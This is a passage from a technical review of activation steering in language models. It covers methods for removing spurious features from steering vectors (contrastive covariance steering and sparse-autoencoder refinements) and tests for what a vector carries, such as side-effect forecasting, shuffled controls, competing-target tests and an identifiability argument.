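Xenos and colleagues developed contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which uses examples of other concepts to find directions that aren't specific to the target concept. It needs labels for the concepts but not for topics or other spurious features.

1. Average each example's activations over its tokens, then average the examples of each concept $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. The mean of all the class means, $\mu_G$, is the common centre, and the target's displacement from it is $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$.
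2. Compute a scatter matrix for each concept from its $n_c$ activations $h$:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{h \in c} (h - \mu_G)(h - \mu_G)^{\top}$$

For any unit vector $w$, $w^{\top} S_c\, w$ is the average squared distance of the examples from the common centre along $w$. It is large if the examples vary a lot along $w$ or all lie far to one side of the centre.

3. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, $\mathcal{N}_t$, from that of the target. The weight $r$ sets how heavily they count:

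$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} S_c$$

4. Keep the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues. These are the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the other concepts.
5. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix $W_t$ and keep only the part of the displacement that lies in their subspace:

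$$v_t = W_t W_t^{\top}\delta_t$$

A case with two dimensions shows what this can and can't remove. Suppose the target's displacement is 2.0 along a concept direction and 1.5 along a topic direction, so its cosine with the concept is 0.8. Examples of the target have a variance of 1 in each direction around their own mean. The other concepts have a scatter of 1 along the concept direction but 9 along the topic direction, because their examples cover many topics. With $r = 1$,

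$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 3.25 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & -5.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is about $(0.96, 0.27)$. Keeping only that direction removes most of the topic component and raises the cosine with the concept from 0.8 to 0.96.

If the other concepts instead had a scatter of only 1 along the topic direction, the leading eigenvector would point exactly along the original displacement, and the method would remove nothing. CCS can therefore remove a spurious feature only if it also varies among the other concepts. If bullet lists appear only in the target's examples, CCS cannot separate them from the target.

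The method can also remove wanted signal that the target concept shares with related concepts. In AxBench tests by Xenos and colleagues, the score was 0.811 with 10 comparison concepts and 0.814 with 20, then declined with 50. They suggest that a large pool adds noise or includes concepts that correlate with the target.

### How much the projection recovers

In the planted-topic experiment from the first section, CCS came close to the "oracle", which subtracted the known topic direction.

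| Vector built from the skewed data | Cosine with the topic direction | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| CCS, without topic labels | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Oracle, with topic labels | 0 (by construction) | 0.583 |

CCS closed 86% of the gap between the unrepaired vector and the oracle. This is good evidence that it can remove an unlabelled confound. Topic is probably a favourable case, though, since examples of other concepts usually vary in topic too.

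In the main comparison, CCS beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the scores for Gemma.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Prompting | Mean difference | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Big Five personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
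| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

Prompting still scored highest on AxBench in all three models (0.97 to 1.05). Many AxBench concepts are topics, such as fishing or islands, and a short instruction to keep mentioning the topic works well. CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks, though by only 0.5 points on Qwen's personality scores.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from removing confounds. Adding the projection to an ordinary mean difference raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36, so the gain doesn't come only from the different centring. But the tuned value of $r$ was 0 for 5 of the 21 combinations of model and emotion. At that setting, the other concepts' scatter has no effect on the projection, which keeps the directions the target's own examples occupy most. This may filter out noise, but it doesn't specifically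 suppress what other concepts share.

The benchmark scores also don't measure off-target shifts beyond fluency and relevance. In a study with 23 human raters, answers steered with CCS expressed the concepts best, but they were less relevant to the instruction than unsteered answers in 41% of comparisons. But CCS declined less than the other methods in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 36% to 10% with the ordinary mean difference, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

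### Why a steering vector misleads a sparse autoencoder

CCS removes directions without saying what they represent. A sparse autoencoder can give more readable components, because many of its features correspond to a recognisable concept. It has an encoder that turns an activation $a$ into feature strengths and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

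The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero and allows no negative ones. Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$ in the decoder.

Feeding the steering vector straight into the encoder is a misleading way to identify which features to delete. Mayne and colleagues showed why, using a corrigibility vector for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

Their first reason is that a steering vector isn't the kind of input the autoencoder was trained on. Its norm is much smaller than an ordinary activation's, so the encoder's constant term $b_{\text{enc}}$ largely determines the result. The two strongest features for the corrigibility vector had strengths of 95.04 and 36.34. The same two features were also the strongest for a vector of zeros, at 89.06 and 35.94.

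Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Some components of ordinary activations are present whatever the text, and the encoder's constants compensate for them. For example, one feature has a constant of 86.20 because activations usually point strongly away from it. Subtracting negative examples from positive ones cancels these components, and scaling up the difference doesn't restore them.

The second reason is that a steering vector can point away from a feature, and the autoencoder can't represent this. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. The encoder should give these features negative values, but it returns zero.

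A negative component can also show up as a different, positive feature. Mayne and colleagues found a feature that was active on the negative prompts and had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a second feature, which was rarely active on either the positive or negative prompts. A vector pointing away from the first feature therefore pointed towards the second, so the decomposition included the second feature even though it had almost nothing to do with the data. Deleting that feature as contamination would have removed part of the real contrast.

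One proposal is to run the autoencoder on the positive and negative activations separately and then subtract the feature strengths. Every input is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative. However, each difference depends on two imperfect reconstructions.

### Amplifying the features that separate the two sides

Later methods follow part of this advice by applying the autoencoder to activations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, change the activations before computing the vector. They score each feature by how well it separates the positive examples from the negative ones. As *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) writes the score,

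$$s_j = \frac{|\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-}|}{V_j^{+} + V_j^{-}}$$

where $\bar f_j^{+}$ and $\bar f_j^{-}$ are the feature's average strengths on the two sides and $V_j^{+}$ and $V_j^{-}$ are its variances. The method multiplies the $k$ highest-scoring features by a factor $m$, between 10 and 100 in the main experiments, and leaves the others unchanged. It then rebuilds the activations, adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and takes the mean difference as usual.

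Working this through gives a simple formula for the new vector, where $K$ is the set of selected features:

$$v' = v + (m - 1)\sum_{j \in K}\left(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-}\right) d_j$$

So the method doesn't subtract any noise. It makes the selected features larger, which leaves everything else as a smaller share of the vector.

That helps against random noise but may make a systematic confound worse, because consistent features score higher and a spurious feature that appears in nearly every positive example is very consistent. For example, a feature for the target behaviour with an average difference of 2.0 and a variance of 1.0 on each side scores 1, while a bullet-list feature with an average difference of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25 on each side scores 2. No person or model checks what the selected features mean.

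Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each. The method raised the success rate of mean-difference vectors by between 2 and 16 percentage points. The largest gain was for political speech, from 20% to 36%, while corrigibility rose only from 28% to 30%, which is one answer out of 50. The method has up to 35 possible combinations of $k$ and $m$, so if they tuned and tested it on the same prompts, some of the smaller gains could be luck.

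Amplifying the unselected features instead, in a version that uses a linear probe, generally made steering worse. This suggests that the selected features are more useful for steering. It doesn't show that they are free of confounds, because the success rate doesn't measure whether an answer also became longer or changed its layout.

### Subtracting features that a language model calls irrelevant

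In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose features by their meaning. Their method, SAE-RSV, is for small datasets. They used 50 multiple-choice pairs for each of five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

One method first finds every feature that is stronger on the positive side. GPT-4o-mini then uses a short description of each feature to classify it as relevant to the target behaviour or as noise. For a vector about preferring short-term rewards, it kept features for urgency and limited time and rejected features for numerical data and for expressions of regret or gratitude. On average, it classed 104 features as noise and only 7.6 as relevant.

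The rejected features, $I$, form a noise vector weighted by their average strength on the positive examples:

$$v_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{j \in I} \frac{\bar f_j^{+}}{\sum_{i \in I} \bar f_i^{+}}\, d_j$$

Wang and colleagues then look for related features that the small dataset missed. They convert each feature's description into a text embedding, which is a vector representing its meaning, and calculate

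$$s_c = \text{mean cosine with relevant features} - \text{mean cosine with noise features}$$

After checking the best candidates for relevance, they average the directions of those that pass to get $v_{\text{useful}}$. The final vector combines all three parts with separately tuned weights:

$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

| Vector | Average success over five behaviours |
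|---|---|
| Ordinary mean difference | 45.6% |
| Noise features subtracted | 49.2% |
| Related features added | 52.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

Adding features helped twice as much as subtracting them. Subtraction raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points, or 9 more successes among 250 answers, and the experiment had no control that subtracted a random set of features. GPT-4o-mini was used both to classify which features belonged to a behaviour and to judge whether the answers showed it.

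The weights in the noise vector are a bigger problem, because they reflect how strong a feature is on the positive side rather than how much it contributes to the steering vector. Suppose a feature for numbers averages 5.0 on the positive side and 4.9 on the negative side, while one for bullet lists averages 1.0 and 0. The steering vector contains 0.1 of the first and 1.0 of the second, but the noise vector contains five times as much of the first as of the second. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, removing all of the list component requires $\alpha_2 = 6$. That also subtracts 5.0 of the number feature, leaving −4.9 of it, so the resulting vector pushes the model strongly away from numbers.

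Subtracting $(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-})\,d_j$ for each rejected feature would avoid this. It would also let a researcher screen features that are stronger on the negative side, which Wang and colleagues leave out. If the negative answers contain more apologies, for example, the vector steers away from apologising and their method doesn't correct it. Mayne and colleagues found that about half of the active features for corrigibility were stronger on the negative side.

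Choosing which features to remove based on their descriptions can also lead to keeping unwanted features or removing useful ones. A feature about urgency may seem relevant to short-term rewards but make the answers sound hurried, while a feature about numerical data may seem irrelevant but be part of how the model compares a small reward now with a larger one later. Steering with each feature on its own would be a better way to decide than relying on its description.

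### Training an autoencoder on the differences

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* tests components by steering with them. To address the objections to decomposing a vector, it also trains a new sparse autoencoder on activation differences, so that the autoencoder learns to handle differences as input. The autoencoder still allows only positive feature strengths, but because it learns its features from differences, it can learn "less of something" as a separate feature.

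The autoencoder has only 16 features, about four of which are active for each difference. Its decoder has no constant term, so every reconstructed difference is just a sum of feature directions. A language model then compares ordinary answers with answers steered by each direction and describes what changed. Other language-model judges test whether each description fits on new instructions, and drop directions that are irrelevant or duplicate one another.

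The experiments used two datasets, two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two layers in each model. One dataset contrasted questions about biomedical research with general instructions. Its mean-difference vector produced a mixture of themes, which the method separated into directions such as cell signalling, medical treatment, disease and references to research studies. One direction made the model use the word "patients" frequently. Someone who wants a vector for biomedical knowledge could reasonably call that direction spurious and project it out.

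The researchers measured how consistent a direction's effect is by having a judge name the main concept that steering added to each answer, then computing the average cosine similarity between embeddings of those names. The separated directions were more consistent than the mean difference in seven of eight settings, with averages of 0.29 to 0.55 compared with 0.14 to 0.50. In the exception, the mean-difference vector for unsafe content already focused narrowly on cyberattacks.

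However, the autoencoder may not be the main reason. Replacing it with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of a dataset, made the same procedure more consistent in five of the eight settings. The filtering also explains part of the advantage over the mean difference. The autoencoder did offer different directions, and finer ones as the number of features grew.

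A researcher also can't tell from consistency which components to remove. As described in the first section, removing one component changed the model's behaviour, which is some evidence that the directions are more than labels. The effect was much clearer at the earlier of the two layers.

One drawback of the method is that it needs a lot of data. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* used 8,192 prompts with responses from each dataset, far more than most steering vectors need. The paper also reports that the directions change with the training sample, the random starting point and the number of features, and that they don't cover everything in the data. The directions aren't perpendicular either, so projecting one out can remove part of another, as in the overlapping bullet-list example.

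### Repairing the vector or the data

Every repair needs some information that the mean difference doesn't contain, and each has its own blind spots.

| Repair | What it needs in advance | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the dataset | a list of spurious features and a measure of each | unlisted features, overlap inside the model |
| Counterfactual pairs | a way to change the behaviour and nothing else | traces of the editing, overlap inside the model |
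| Projecting out a direction | a good direction for each spurious feature | unlisted features, target signal lost through overlap |
| CCS | other concepts whose examples vary in the spurious feature | features found only with the target |
| Zhao and colleagues' amplification | an autoencoder trained on the model's activations | consistent confounds, which it can enlarge |
| SAE-RSV | the same, plus accurate descriptions of its features | features stronger on the negative side |
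| *Disentangling Steering Vectors* | thousands of examples and a decision about what to remove | components the small autoencoder doesn't separate |

The main advantage of repairing the vector is that researchers can use other data. Even when a feature appears in every positive example and no negative one, they can estimate its direction from unrelated texts, as Stolfo and colleagues did with formatting instructions, and subtract it. Repair can also reduce overlap between features inside the model, which remains even with perfectly balanced data.

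Counterfactual pairs also cancel unlisted features, and they work better when a feature's effect varies with context. If a bullet list shifts the activation one way in a recipe and another way in an apology, no single direction describes both shifts, but a pair with the same list on both sides mostly cancels either one.

Subtracting a component cannot add signal that was missing from the data. For example, when Gao and colleagues removed the letter component from their vector, the remainder had little effect on meaning. A weak result after cleaning may mean that the original vector worked mainly through the spurious feature, or that the repair also removed some of the target. Comparing full projection with the gentler subtraction can help tell these explanations apart, since only full projection removes the overlap.

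Removing a component also shortens the vector, and many researchers rescale vectors to a fixed length before steering. In Xenos and colleagues' skewed example, removing a component with a cosine of 0.849 leaves 53% of the original length. Restoring the length multiplies everything that remains by 1.9, including noise and any confound that wasn't removed. It's therefore better to fix the large imbalances in the data first and use projection for what is left. Researchers comparing the original and repaired vectors should match them by their effect on the target behaviour as well as by length.

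## Testing what a vector carries

Carefully constructed contrastive pairs and repairs make contamination less likely, but tests are needed to find out whether any remains. Each test can rule out some explanations for a steering effect but not others. This section starts with the tests that are easiest to run because they require no steering.

### Checks on the data and the vector

The first test uses a variant of the word-frequency classifier described earlier. This variant is trained only on nuisance features such as token count, number of bullet points and a sentiment score, because the words also indicate the target behaviour. Accuracy near 50% on held-out texts rules out any large imbalance in those features. With 100 held-out texts, the standard error is 5 points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of almost 60%.

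A classifier can identify the positive texts accurately from a spurious feature that adds little to the steering vector. In the first section's invented example, each extra token shifts the activation by 0.05. If every positive text is exactly one token longer than its partner, a classifier that compares the partners' lengths will always be right, but length adds only 0.05 to a vector with a target component of 2.0.

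The second check therefore computes the steering vector's cosines with reference vectors for length, sentiment and layout. These reference vectors are built from texts in which the target behaviour doesn't vary, using the same layer, token and template. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of about ±0.016, so even 0.1 is unlikely to be chance. However, vectors from the same template can share a generic component, so a fairer benchmark is the length vector's cosines with several unrelated steering vectors. Inspecting the data with a sparse autoencoder can suggest more features to test.

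A high cosine is a good reason to recheck the data, but a low one doesn't rule out a problem with the vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tested this by steering two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B with about 50 vectors each and scoring the answers for 67 behaviours. The best cosine-based measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, had a correlation of 0.01 to 0.24 with the measured effect on refusal.

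One reason cosine similarity can't fully predict side effects is that it gives one value for a pair of vectors, while steering with each vector can affect the other behaviour differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like these, which no single similarity score can predict.

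### Forecasting side effects

The same paper proposes a better forecast, which also needs no steering. It uses ordinary answers from the model, between 1,288 and 2,039 of them, to fit two things:

- a linear map $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers after the steered layer from the activation at the steered layer;
- a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$, which predicts a judge model's score for that behaviour from the later activation.

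The forecast for steering vector $v$ is then

$$\hat M_j = (Wv)\cdot r_j$$

The map estimates what the steering vector becomes a few layers later, and the probe estimates how much of behaviour $j$ the result contains. The forecast isn't symmetric, because it represents the steered behaviour with a vector and the affected behaviour with a probe.

Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at ranking the effects. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could measure reliably.

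Effect sizes depended mostly on the affected behaviour. Some behaviours change easily whichever vector is added, and a behaviour's average response to other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. The method is therefore most useful for choosing what to measure. Someone worried about length or layout could train probes for them in the same way.

### Measuring the output at several strengths

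Steered answers show directly whether a suspected feature affects the output. Researchers can count tokens and bullet points and score sentiment at several positive and negative steering strengths, then fit a slope for each property. A flat slope rules out an average off-target shift in that property on those prompts, within the precision of the measurement.

The forecasting study measured the side effects of steering with five strengths, four samples at each strength and 96 prompts. Between a third and a half of the tested combinations of steered and measured behaviour showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 per vector. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed it by about 0.007 in a small control test, so a generic disturbance can't explain these effects.

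About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which explanation, examples and initiative rose or fell together. Token count explained little of this pattern, accounting for at most 19% of the side effects. A vector can therefore pass a length check and still make answers more elaborate, for example by adding unrequested suggestions.

An average can hide changes that cancel each other out. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to acknowledge a planted hint when reasoning about a multiple-choice question. They counted the answers that gained an acknowledgement separately from those that lost one. With one hint, about the question's grading, 15% of Gemma-3-12B's answers gained an acknowledgement and 15% lost one, so the average hardly moved even though steering had changed 30% of the answers.

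Splitting the results by a nuisance value is often the most informative step. Reassigning the answer letters and testing a vector on rules that need no repair, both described earlier, are splits of this kind. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) provides another, for a vector meant to make models correct users instead of agreeing with them. In a sycophancy dataset, the right answer usually contradicts the user, so correcting the error and opposing the user coincide. Luo and colleagues separated the two with 64 facts, each used in one prompt where the user is wrong and another where the user is right.

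Scoring Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways each gave four cases. The vector raised the score in all four when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper would normally report. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like opposition to the user than factual correction.

The results were different for free-form answers. According to three human raters, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, without lowering its accuracy when the user was right. Qwen's answers barely changed. An automatic judge was too inaccurate to replace the raters, so its labels need checking against human ones before anyone relies on a difference like this.

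### Random and shuffled vectors

Control vectors help to interpret a steering effect. Steering with a random vector of the same length tests whether any change of that size would produce the effect. A label-shuffled vector is computed from the real extraction data after randomly reassigning the positive and negative labels, to test whether any split of that data would produce it.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at different stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. They also built control vectors at five of those stages, using three random seeds and flipping each example's label with probability 0.5. The controls' effects stayed near zero, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, while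 the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points out of 100.

This is good evidence that the effect depends on how the examples were divided. It says nothing about which difference between the two sides caused it. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the mean activations of the true positives and negatives. After shuffling, suppose a fraction $p_1$ of the new positive group and $p_2$ of the new negative group are true positives. The shuffled vector is

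$$v_{\text{shuf}} = (p_1 - p_2)(\mu_+ - \mu_-) + \text{noise}$$

The bracket on the right is the original steering vector, so shuffling shrinks the target behaviour and every spurious feature by the same factor.

In the first section's example, the vector contained 2.0 of a helpful tone and 2.4 of bullet lists. If the new groups contain 54% and 46% true positives, the factor is 0.08, which leaves 0.16 of the tone and 0.19 of the lists. Now suppose a judge rates answers as helpful only because they have lists. The real vector will still beat the shuffled one easily, and it will also beat a random vector, since a random direction contains almost nothing of either component.

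The persona vectors could have this problem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give an example for impoliteness in which the positive prompt describes someone with no patience for social niceties, and the negative prompt describes someone warm and attentive who always takes the time to help. Text from the first prompt is probably more negative in sentiment as well as ruder. Neither control could distinguish a rudeness vector from a negativity vector.

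### When shuffling leaves the signal in place

Shuffling removes the signal only on average. A single shuffled vector, rescaled to the length of the real one, can still point in nearly the same direction. Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens with 128 anti-sycophancy examples at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B.

They compared the real vector with 320 random directions, 320 random directions within the eight dimensions where activations vary most, and 320 shuffled vectors, computed after swapping the two sides of each pair with probability 0.5. They adjusted the strength of each of these 960 vectors until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount on unrelated prompts, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This makes the comparison fairer than giving the vectors equal length, because vectors of equal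 length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

| Control | Typical size of cosine with the real vector (standard deviation) | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within main dimensions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

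The real vector changed the logit gap between two answers by 4.23. This effect was significantly larger than the effects of both kinds of random vector at the 0.01 level Luo and colleagues had set in advance, but not significantly larger than those of the shuffled vectors (p = 0.016). The four shuffled vectors with larger effects had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so they were close copies of it. This result therefore doesn't show that an arbitrary split of the data works as well as the real one.

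The leak comes from rescaling. Let $d_i$ be the activation difference within pair $i$, and $u$ the direction of their average. Random swaps leave a component along $u$ whose typical size is the root mean square of $d_i \cdot u$, divided by $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. The shuffled vector's whole length shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$ too, so the sample size cancels and the typical cosine is about

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

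Adding pairs therefore doesn't help. The leak is also worst in datasets whose pairs differ in nearly the same way. If every pair had the same difference, every shuffled vector would be the real vector or its opposite after rescaling. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

One easy precaution is to report the cosine between each shuffled vector and the real one, which needs no further model runs. Another is to swap exactly half of the pairs, so that whatever all pairs have in common cancels. Luo and colleagues used a version of this in later tests, with eight swaps in every block of 16. The figures above don't apply to that version, so its remaining alignment with the real vector has to be measured separately.

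The 960 vectors also show how little precision a steering vector needs to succeed.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the real vector had almost three-quarters of its effect. If other vectors behave similarly, a heavily contaminated vector could score nearly as well as a clean one. Directions unrelated to the real vector had more than a quarter of its effect, so part of a vector's gain over the unsteered model can be independent of its specific direction. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool controls that differ in more than their cosine.

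Luo and colleagues' full test also requires the worst-affected questions to do better under the vector than under the controls. The anti-sycophancy vector failed this part against all three controls, and seven of the 128 questions moved the wrong way by at least 1.5. Vectors for continuing an English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen and DeepSeek, so it is possible to pass. A detoxification vector passed only in DeepSeek. These passes are fragile, because none survived a check that slightly relaxed the statistical assumption behind the shuffling.

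### A vector for a rival target

A better way to control for a feature that accompanies the labels is to build a second steering vector with the same unwanted feature but a different target. Xu and Sun (2026) call this the competing-target test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian deontology, where whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, and another for act utilitarianism, where it depends only on the resulting welfare.

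Each vector came from the difference between an instruction to apply one framework and a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. The contrast therefore contains a request to apply some ethical framework, $r$, as well as the content of the particular framework, $k$ or $u$:

$$v_K = r + k, \qquad v_U = r + u$$

If $g$ is the direction that raises the Kantian score fastest, adding a small amount of $r+k$ or $r+u$ changes that score by $g\cdot r + g\cdot k$ or $g\cdot r + g\cdot u$, respectively. Subtracting the second change from the first removes $g\cdot r$, the effect of the generic request, and leaves $g\cdot(k-u)$. Subtracting the effect of a random vector doesn't remove $g\cdot r$, because a random vector contains no $r$.

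Xu and Sun steered Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on eight moral dilemmas that they hadn't used to extract the vectors. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each framework. They defined specificity as the target's score under its own vector minus its score under the rival's, averaged over both targets. They set 1/12, or half a point on the judge's six-point rubric, as the smallest difference they would consider useful. They then used an equivalence test, which can support a claim that a difference is small, to check whether specificity was below that threshold.

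The gap between the changes in the two scores was below the margin in all three models, with all three ways of computing the vectors and at both positive strengths. The two vectors moved both scores alike, and at the lower strength they produced identical answers in a fifth to more than half of the comparisons. Prompting did separate the frameworks, with a gap of 0.75 to 1. Xu and Sun got the same result when they repeated the test on 24 more dilemmas with one type of vector at the higher strength.

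The geometry fits this result. The part that distinguishes the two vectors accounts for only 5% to 8% of their squared length, which implies a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between them. The shared part points in a similar direction to the vector for a generic instruction to apply an ethical framework. It is much less similar to a vector for an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, so added text alone doesn't explain it.

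Weak steering could also make two vectors look interchangeable, and the strengths in the main experiment were at most half the natural size of the activation difference. Xu and Sun therefore tried the full difference and twice that. No pair of vectors separated the frameworks by more than about a sixth as much as prompting did. At twice the natural size, vectors built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did separate the tones, by a quarter to four-tenths as much as prompting did, which shows that the test can detect a specific vector when there is one.

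A second judge agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scale, which is a weakness in the scores, though both judges reached the same verdicts. The direction $v_K - v_U$ is a partial remedy for the vectors. Applied at more than its natural strength, it recovered, before the answers deteriorated, 25–40% of the separation that prompting produced.

When a dataset is contaminated, the rival vector has to come from data with the same contamination. Suppose the polite answers in a dataset came from a chat model and the blunt ones from people. A useful rival would be a humour vector built from funny answers by the same chat model and serious answers by people. If the politeness vector raises politeness clearly more than the humour vector does, the shared source can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't control for features that only one of the datasets has, so it's worth repeating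 the first checks on the rival's data.

### Agreement across datasets

Researchers can test whether a vector reflects quirks of its dataset by building another vector for the same target from a second dataset. Nguyen and colleagues did this with four kinds of hint, including a suggestion from a Stanford professor and a tag in the question's metadata, and with three question sets. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3-12B, where it raised the share of answers that acknowledged the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

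Vectors built from one kind of hint worked about as well on a second kind as vectors built for that second kind. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.87 with how steerable the new hint was, but at only 0.11 with how steerable the original hint was. For transfer between question sets, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.22. Shared test questions inflate the higher figures somewhat, but the pattern held when Nguyen and colleagues split the questions in half to correct for this.

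Such agreement makes it unlikely that the wording of one hint explains the effect, but a feature shared by every dataset still could. For example, all four hints pointed to a wrong answer, and steering might just have drawn more attention to the hint. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by counting how often the model chose the suggested answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steered Gemma-3-12B chose it about as often as before (70%, compared with 71%) but acknowledged the hint more often (54%, up from 47%).

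Vectors can point in similar directions but have different effects, or the reverse, so it's safer to compare effects as well as cosines. Three of the four hint vectors in Gemma-3-12B had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. But a vector from BBH, a set of reasoning problems, transferred to other question sets even though it wasn't aligned with their vectors. Qwen's vectors were moderately aligned but had little effect on two of the three sets.

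The distance between positive and negative activations is an even poorer guide. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of public figures. The separation between a behaviour's positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score that steering achieved. With 50 behaviours, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24. Bas and Novak describe separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it's unclear which one they tested. Even without this result, there is little reason to trust separation as a sign of quality, because a spurious feature adds to it as readily as the target does.

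### Why output tests can't identify a unique vector

Even a perfect record in output tests wouldn't establish what a vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a proof of this for small steering strengths. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits with respect to the steered activation. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then for any number $\beta$

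$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$$

Infinitely many different vectors then have the same effect on the output, and no test of the output can choose between them.

The proof explicitly assumes that the model's layers are smooth enough for derivatives to exist, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to produce different activations, and that steering can change the output at all. It also requires $v_0$ to exist. Those assumptions don't guarantee this, because a model has more logits than activation dimensions, so $J$ could in principle respond to every direction.

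Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice a model responds to few directions. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied mainly along 57 to 63 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 directions, and later layers may still respond to a direction along which those activations didn't vary. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between how activations vary and what the model responds to.

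Testing on varied prompts should narrow the ambiguity, because $J$ changes with the prompt. Suppose a model has three activation dimensions, and its output depends only on the first for emails and only on the second for code. A test on emails alone misses any component along the second or third dimension, while a test on both kinds of prompt misses only components along the third. Testing a vector on the full range of prompts where it will operate can therefore expose components that a narrower test misses.

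Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the ambiguity persisted when they changed the topic and genre of their prompts, but this experiment is weak evidence. They compared each steering vector with a copy that had a random perpendicular vector added to it. On the original prompts, the vector and its copy differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in their trait scores for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above their threshold of 0.2 for equivalence. They attribute the difference to noisy classifiers. Their logit test, described earlier, also suggests that random additions aren't generally invisible in the sense of the proof. They didn't test methods that search for a direction with the same effect in every environment.

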